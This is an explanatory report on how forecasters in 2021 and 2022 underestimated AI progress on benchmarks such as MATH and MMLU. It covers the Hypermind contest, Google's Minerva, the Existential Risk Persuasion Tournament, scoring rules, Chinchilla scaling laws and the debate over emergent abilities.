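# Forecasting the pace and order of AI progress, and why it was hard in 2022

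## What does it mean to forecast AI progress, and where did AI stand in 2022?

Forecasting AI progress means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when, clearly enough that the predictions can be checked later. Researchers make these forecasts in surveys, generalist forecasters make them in tournaments, and analysts make them with models that project computing power and spending. Governments and companies use the forecasts to judge what they need to prepare for and how soon.

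The forecasts of 2021 and 2022 are a good test of AI forecasting. Several of them concerned named exams with fixed dates, so anyone can compare the predicted numbers with the results. Most forecasters, including specialists, expected language models (programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text) to improve much more slowly than they did. Many also expected separate systems for separate fields. A forecaster can easily make one of these mistakes without the other.

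### Pace, order and effects in the world

Pace is how fast a measured capability improves, such as how much the best score on a mathematics exam rises each year. Order is which capabilities arrive first, for instance whether machines can write working software before they can tidy a kitchen. A forecast can also be about AI's effects on employment, productivity or other parts of the world.

A 2016 survey shows that a forecast can get the pace of AI progress roughly right and the order wrong. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach a long list of milestones. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 essay in Planned Obsolescence, reports that the experts' probabilities held up reasonably well overall, but that games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected and language, including programming, advanced faster. For example, the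 experts expected AI to write Python code for algorithms like quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, around 2026, but it did so in 2021. The survey would have been a fairly good guide to how far AI as a whole would get, but a poor one for a firm deciding whether to prepare first for robots or for automatic programming.

AI's effects on society can also lag behind its capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it begins to change society measurably. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human authors checked and revised it.) In the report's example, a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work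 at least as well as people) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades, though Sarma and colleagues warn that software spreads much faster than electric motors did. Most of the forecasts relevant here are about capability, so a badly wrong forecast of an AI's exam score does not by itself discredit anyone's view about jobs.

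### Two yardsticks: MMLU and MATH

Forecasting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Much of the record of AI progress in 2021 and 2022 comes from two benchmarks created by a group around Dan Hendrycks at the University of California, Berkeley.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first of these benchmarks, known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and many of them come from practice material for real exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. One of the easier questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76,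 but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets that both ends count would choose 75. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based partly on strong candidates' results in the real exams and partly on educated guesses.

GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released that year, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on question answering, scored 48.9%. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored no better than chance, so anyone who had tested only those would have seen no progress.

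MATH is a harder kind of test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The model has to write out an answer instead of choosing from options, so guessing rarely works. A program standardises the notation and checks whether the answer matches the correct one. In one of the easier problems, a boy has three identical yellow marbles and one each of red, green and blue, and the model must work out how many different pairs he could pick. He can pick two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7.

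The models Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students each had an hour to attempt 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The sample was small, and the time limit may have held the students back. One reader who commented on the Planned Obsolescence essay had gone through the problems and thought many, perhaps most, were routine.

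Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models would be enough. They calculated that, if the trend they saw continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40% accuracy. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10^11. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering. A forecaster who read this paper in 2021 and accepted its findings had good reason to expect slow progress.

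### How to read a probabilistic forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over the possible scores for next year instead of naming just one. Her median is the score that she thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. Percentiles generalise this idea. She gives a 10% chance that the result will fall below her 10th percentile, and the median is the 50th. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and over many forecasts such intervals should contain the result about nine times in ten. Suppose her median for MMLU is 60%, with a 90% interval from 50% to 72%. A result of 68% would be above her median but within her interval, while her forecast gives at most a 5% chance of a result of 80% or higher.

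In mid-2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the MATH and MMLU benchmark papers, forecast the best scores on both benchmarks a year later. According to Planned Obsolescence, the actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. This means he had put 41% of his probability on lower MATH scores and 59% on higher ones. The result was slightly below his median forecast for MATH and somewhat above it for MMLU, and both were well within his 90% intervals.

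Two results that fall comfortably within a forecaster's intervals prove little, since very wide intervals would contain them too. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that someone gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3's calibration and found that its average confidence on a subject differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

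A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration is also harder to judge when questions are related, which matters a good deal for AI. Ten questions about language models in the same year can all depend on one breakthrough, and if it comes unexpectedly, the ten misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

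A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, so that one can compare forecasters. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% earns 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a shrug of 50% earns 0.25 either way. The rule rewards honesty, and a line of algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes the probability is r but announces p, the score she should expect is

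r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The last term does not depend on what she announces, so she does best by setting p equal to r.

Another common scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gave an event 1% and someone who gave it 10% get similar Brier scores when it happens (0.98 and 0.81), but the logarithmic penalty for the first is twice as large. How badly a forecaster scores after a surprise can therefore depend on the scoring rule as well as the probability they gave.

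### The systems of mid-2022

GPT-3 was two years old in 2022 and still the natural reference point. A user could type a few worked examples, and the model would continue the pattern without retraining, which is called few-shot prompting. It could write passable prose, translate, and answer factual questions, but its performance was very uneven. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, about the score expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could spell out the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It could take in only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), or 1,500 English words, at a time.

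OpenAI's Codex, from 2021, was a GPT model trained further on public code. It solved about 29% of a set of 164 short Python exercises on the first attempt, and GitHub used it in Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Codex wrote functions, but it did not run a program, read the error message and keep revising the code until it worked.

Google and DeepMind made two larger advances in the spring of 2022. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, could explain jokes, and it solved 58% of school-level word problems in one test when its prompt included worked examples. A year earlier, on harder problems, writing out the steps had lowered models' accuracy. DeepMind's Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on far more text for its size, and it beat much bigger models. It scored about 68% on MMLU, where forecasters in a 2021 contest had expected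 57%. At the end of June, Google presented Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. It scored 50% on MATH, against a forecast of about 13%.

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, produced convincing images from a one-sentence description, but it garbled lettering and often put colours on the wrong objects.

The most impressive agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and react to results, played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2. Each system learned a single game through enormous numbers of simulated matches, and none could answer a question in English. In May 2022, DeepMind introduced Gato, an attempt to combine game playing with other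 abilities, including language, in a single network. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist systems. It reached at least half of the specialist's score on about 450 of its 604 control tasks, but its conversation was poor.

In mid-2022, no AI system could reliably complete an ordinary office task on a computer, such as finding out why two spreadsheets disagreed and correcting the wrong one. None could be trusted to flag its own mistakes. Conversation, images and long-range game play were also mostly handled by separate models. Gato, the main exception, was mediocre at most of what it did. People who expected AI to remain specialised were extrapolating from the systems they could see.

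AI systems are far more capable in autumn 2026. OpenAI's own figures, from its September 2026 launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, give the model 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on a computer desktop. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra first, at 166, on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 overall but ahead in software engineering. Open problems remain hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 unsolved conjectures and $300 of computing for each, and Astra settled 3% of them while the other four settled none. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's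 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi describes the new OpenAI model as able to solve extremely hard problems but oddly bad at working out what the user wanted.

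## How wrong were the forecasts made in 2021 and 2022?

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a contest that left an unusually clear record of how far people misjudged language models. It ran on Hypermind, which pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people took part before entries closed at the end of September. They forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

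Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a program can recognise what people are doing in short videos. The fourth measures the share of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, that a program still labels correctly after an adversary makes small changes to the pixels to fool it.

A score counted if a research paper or a laboratory's official announcement reported it, even if the laboratory had not released the model. The table gives the crowd's central forecast for June 2022 and the actual result.

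| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the crowd's 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. The other two results were inside the intervals but near the edges.

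On MATH, the crowd expected the best score to rise from 6.9% by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. The crowd forecast roughly 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so models reached the score expected in 2025 almost exactly three years early. Steinhardt had thought these forecasts were too high when he first saw them. He believed that most people would get less than half of the problems right. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for any model.

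The MMLU error is smaller but in some ways worse, because the forecast failed so quickly. In December 2021, just over two months after the contest closed, DeepMind's language model Gopher scored 60.0%, already above the crowd's forecast for June 2022. Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March.

Resistance to attack is a safety property, so Steinhardt was worried that the score on attacked images came in below forecast while the other scores came in above. But the shortfall was under 4 points on a single benchmark, and the score was within the crowd's interval. The result is stronger evidence that the forecasts erred in both directions than that safety research in general was lagging.

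### Minerva and the jump on MATH

The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, the Google model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google made it by further training PaLM, mostly on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. Programs that clean web text for training usually strip out mathematical formatting, so a model may never be trained on a complete equation, but the Google team kept the formatting.

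Minerva had no calculator or other tools. Its prompt contained four solved problems, and it wrote out its own solution step by step. For the record score, it attempted each problem 64 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and gave the most common final answer. Suppose 20 of the 64 attempts reach the correct answer, 7, and the other 44 are scattered over a dozen wrong answers. Minerva then answers 7, although fewer than a third of its attempts were right. Voting helps because mistakes usually lead to many different answers, while correct solutions lead to the same one. It fails when a common mistake leads most attempts to the same wrong answer.

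Lewkowycz and colleagues tested models of three sizes on MATH, which makes it possible to see where the gains came from.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Size alone added only about 7 points to PaLM's score between the smallest model and the largest, which had more than sixty times as many parameters. The extra mathematical training added 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting added another 17. Even the smallest Minerva, with one attempt per problem, beat the crowd's forecast of 12.7%. So did OpenAI's publicly available davinci-002, which scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it.

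The table also shows what was wrong with the calculation by Hendrycks and colleagues that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3 had. The calculation extended the trend in model size while holding the training text and the method of answering fixed, but both changed.

In *Minerva*, Google's public announcement of the model, two of its creators, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), mention a common belief that machines would need new architectures, outside tools or even a "more profound paradigm shift" to solve such problems. Minerva kept PaLM's architecture. About half of the errors they examined were calculation mistakes, and the rest were steps that did not follow. Minerva also sometimes reached the right answer by faulty reasoning and received full credit on the benchmark. Dyer and Gur-Ari put the rate of these false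 successes below 8% for the 62-billion-parameter version, which is too low to account for much of the surprise.

Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the contest's first questions resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The best previously published score was 6.9%, so if Google had waited one more day, the question would have resolved at about 7% and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. A one-year forecast of a benchmark score is partly a forecast of when a laboratory will publish, especially when few teams are working on that benchmark. Even with the delay, the crowd's forecast of about 21% for June 2023 would still have been too low. The MMLU result doesn't depend on Google's publication date.

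### Was the contest at fault?

Perhaps the contest simply produced bad forecasts. The prizes were small. Each benchmark had a pool of $5,000 for all four years, so the average participant could expect about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per forecast. The organisers set aside only $3,000 of the total $30,000 for 2022. If they divided that evenly among the contest's six questions (two were about computing power), the average reward for a 2022 forecast on MATH was about $8, and few people would do a day's research for that. Steinhardt later said that the Hypermind forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or else had not tried very hard.

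However, Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a more careful forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. He chose Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, for its record and its interest in AI. The team had finished first in the first two seasons of INFER, a forecasting competition, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective: 2020–2022*, an account by one of its members. The 50.3% that Google announced in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast, which means Samotsvety saw only about a one-in-four chance that AI would do better than that by 2026. The poorly paid crowd had been more optimistic, with a central forecast of 52% for 2025. Low pay may have made some forecasters careless, but it can't explain why well-paid specialists also underestimated progress.

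Another problem was that Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, so forecasters who were very unsure could not fully express their uncertainty. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, complained about this at the time and said he would have made all his forecasts wider if he could. After the results came in, he estimated a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He did not blame the software for his MATH forecast, which he called quite poor. He had not used the full width available, and he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

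A limit on width may explain why a result fell outside an interval, but it doesn't explain why the median forecast was 12.7%, since forecasters could still put their medians wherever they liked. The software may have affected the median in another way. A participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current best score next to the question, and suspected that this pulled less informed forecasters down towards it. But Samotsvety used different software, which didn't limit the shape of its forecast, and also expected slow progress.

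The forecasters' best excuse is that they had little evidence, but this was also a reason to spread their forecasts widely. When they made their predictions, the only published MATH scores came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and all of them were low. Nobody could tell from these scores whether the models were close to solving many of the problems or nowhere near. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested, while admitting to hindsight, that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance.

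The reader also pointed to LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a program must supply the missing last word of a passage. The best score on it rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. A single case picked after the event is weak evidence, but a 2021 chart of progress on many benchmarks showed a similar pattern, with huge gains soon after a benchmark's release and slower ones later. Forecasters who had consulted the chart would still not have known that Minerva was coming, but they would have had a reason not to treat 50% as nearly impossible. A lack of data is a weaker excuse for the MMLU forecast, since more teams had already worked on that benchmark.

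### The second year

Steinhardt challenged machine-learning researchers to put their own forecasts on record, and in July 2022 he did so himself. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports the outcome. By 30 June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with further training on mathematics, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. GPT-4 itself had scored 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 66th percentile. The forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, were very similar to his but a little more optimistic. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better, because he had underestimated the MMLU score by more than he had overestimated the MATH score.

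The Hypermind crowd had an advantage this time, because its forecasts closed in mid-August, about a month after Steinhardt published his. When he checked in July, its median forecasts were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. The MATH result fell within the crowd's range, but the MMLU result was far outside it. The MMLU forecast was too low even for the systems of the day. Minerva did much better than Chinchilla on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects in MMLU, and Steinhardt calculated that a model combining the strengths of both would already score about 74%.

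Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger contest that ran in the same months. Its participants included AI experts as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. He ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind forecasters.

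The ranking rests on thin evidence. It covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was ranking his own forecasts along with the others. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus expected as of August 2023. Metaculus then gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts, the figures were 15% and 30%. Each figure would have been 5% if the forecasts had matched those of Metaculus. This is decent evidence that the superforecasters' forecasts were too low, but it uses Metaculus as the standard when Metaculus was also being ranked. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) also attracted only 60 forecasters in the three years it was open.

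The second-year results changed Steinhardt's mind about experts. In 2022 he had argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. He based this on his own surprise and his impression that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did, not on recorded forecasts. A year later, the AI experts who had recorded forecasts looked more accurate than the superforecasters. Steinhardt suggests that this was partly selection, since experts who volunteer forecasts may be the more accurate ones, and partly effort, since the experts in the tournament had to commit to probabilities with some money at stake, whereas in 2022 he had been thinking of remarks in hallways.

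Another, simpler reason the forecasts improved is that anyone forecasting in late July 2022 could start from 50.3% on MATH instead of 6.9%, and had just watched the previous forecasts fail. The second year was a fair test of whether people could learn from a large public surprise, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could have predicted that surprise.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

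The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, they worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and revised their forecasts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Participants earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

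These participants had far more time and discussion than the Hypermind crowd, but they still underestimated AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* highlights four of these that concerned AI: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading test based on long passages) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

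| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group thought any of the four outcomes more likely than not, but the experts gave each one two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Because much the same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, the evidence for the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' is closer in strength to that from a single question, which favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios together would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

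The expert figures may also come from very few people. Hadshar reports that nine AI specialists answered one of the tournament's longer-range AI questions and five answered another. In groups that small, one or two participants can shift the median a long way.

In the early stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Google had already announced that its Minerva model scored 50.3%, or was about to. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had failed to foresee Minerva, and that the AI experts may have looked better only because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in later stages. At least one participant quoted Steinhardt's account of the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

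Sometimes the relevant information was not public. A person who entered both contests later wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's results that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it. A few people therefore already knew how an existing model had performed while most forecasters were trying to estimate what future models could do, a disadvantage that skill with public evidence could not fully overcome.

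Discussion did not close the gap between the specialists and the generalists either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views on the threats to humanity, even though both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

Across all 38 resolved questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and two simple algorithms, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts' larger errors there partly explain why their lead on AI disappeared in the average. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was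 $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have known something about language models that the superforecasters did not. It is also possible that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject, and that optimism happened to be right about AI. Four related AI outcomes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

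### When forecasters expected too much of AI

Before these contests, forecasters may have erred in the other direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. It found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Anyone who read it that summer, just before the Hypermind contest opened, would have had a mild reason to lower their forecasts.

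The analysis became part of an argument in 2022. After the MATH and MMLU results, one forecaster proposed that human-level AI would probably also arrive sooner than people expected, since the speed of progress had surprised everyone. Another replied that a few data points should not get so much weight compared with the 64 earlier questions, although MATH and MMLU seemed more relevant than the average Metaculus question. The second forecaster had still shortened their own timeline, partly because of the MATH result, and now gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2050.

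The reply was right about the number of data points, 64 questions against two, but that count doesn't settle the comparison. Forecasts can have a small average bias over dozens of varied questions and still be very wrong on the few about language models. The earlier questions had also all resolved by July 2021, before Gopher, Chinchilla and Minerva, so they could not have shown the change. The old analysis does rule out a general rule that AI always moves faster than forecasters think. Raising every 2022 forecast in the Hypermind contest by even 10 points would have brought the MMLU forecast very close, left the MATH forecast far too low, and increased the error on the attacked images from 4 points to almost 14.

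## Could scaling laws have shown which abilities were coming?

A forecaster in 2022 who wanted a firmer basis than her own judgement could use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a language model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Scaling laws were among the most dependable regularities in machine learning, but they predicted how well a model would guess the next word of a text, and the contests required forecasts of exam scores.

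### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their errors:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. L is the loss, the average penalty per token. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%.

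E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and its training text grow. With α at about 0.35, doubling a model's size cuts the A/N^α term by roughly a fifth.

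The constants that DeepMind published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed about 240 of the data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These constants change the losses a forecaster would project for future models, but they support DeepMind's main advice to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70.

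DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with about the same computing power, so they make a good test case. The corrected constants give the losses in this table.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
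| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.5% |

Gopher and most other large models of the time were trained on too little text for their size. GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Laboratories had been following an earlier scaling law, published in 2020, from which Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra computing power should go mainly into size. With ten times the computing power, a laboratory following that law would make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both by the same factor, about 3.2. Laboratories could therefore build better models for the same money by changing the balance between size and text, and a forecaster who extended the 2020 trend would have missed that gain.

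Even predictions of the loss become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits DeepMind's data well, but that its predictions get worse as the difference in computing power grows between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curve in their results and left it for later work.

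### From average error to exam scores

The predicted loss falls by less than 0.03 between Gopher and Chinchilla, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 13.5% to 13.9%. Nobody could have predicted the 7.5-point rise in MMLU score from this, because the formula does not include exam performance.

GPT-3 is an even clearer example of how models with similar losses can get different exam scores. The formula gives a loss of 2.01 for its size and amount of training text, almost the same as Gopher's, but GPT-3 scored 16 points lower on MMLU. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different text, so the formula does not strictly apply to it. But a forecaster who knew only a future model's size and amount of training text would have had the same problem.

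A lower average loss doesn't guarantee improvement in every subject either. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%. MMLU has fewer than 300 questions per subject on average, so some of these differences may be noise.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a month before DeepMind published the Chinchilla results. They compared predicting a model's individual skills to predicting a day's weather, which is harder than predicting the average for a season. Any one skill is a tiny part of what a language model does, so it can change quickly while the model's average performance barely moves.

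A model can learn a new ability with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose one token in every million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses digits at random has a loss of about 2.3 on those tokens. If it learned to add perfectly, its average loss over all text would fall by about 0.0000023, too little for anyone to notice.

GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues found a smaller jump in Google models that wrote programs. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when model size increased from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase in size. They said it was not clear when or why such jumps happen.

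### How steady gains can look sudden

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number right out of 10 | Chance of getting all 10 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
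| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero before rising sharply. When p is 50%, one more percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the chance of completing the task. At 95%, it adds about 6 points. Small tests can miss the early progress. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model that gets 50% of the steps right and a clearly better one that gets 60% right will each, more likely than not, score zero.

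The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is rarely true. Mistakes may cluster on the hardest tasks. In an extreme case, a model gets every step right on nine tasks out of ten and every step wrong on the tenth. Its success rate per step is still 90%, but it completes 90% of the tasks instead of 35%.

Recovery from errors also changes the result. If a model notices and repairs half of its mistakes before going on, a success rate of 90% per step becomes 95%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. A forecaster who had measured only the first-attempt success rate would miss this. Mistakes can also lower the success rate by making later steps harder. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things leading systems still struggled with.

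Scores on a multiple-choice test can jump even when the questions don't require a chain of steps. The model gets full marks for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no marks otherwise. If a wrong option has 35%, raising the correct option from 20% to 34% doesn't change the score, but a slightly larger rise earns full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general argument that a measure with a cut-off can change sharply even when the underlying quantity changes smoothly. But the score on a whole exam jumps only if the model passes the cut-off on many questions at about the same model size.

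### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the summer of 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the jumps a name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability simply by extending the scores of smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, many from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks.

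Results on Word in Context, a test in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show the risk of explaining failures too quickly. GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt contained one worked example. Its creators suggested that its architecture or training method might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 but about eight times the training compute. Anyone who had taken GPT-3's failure as proof that the approach could not work would have been proved wrong within two years.

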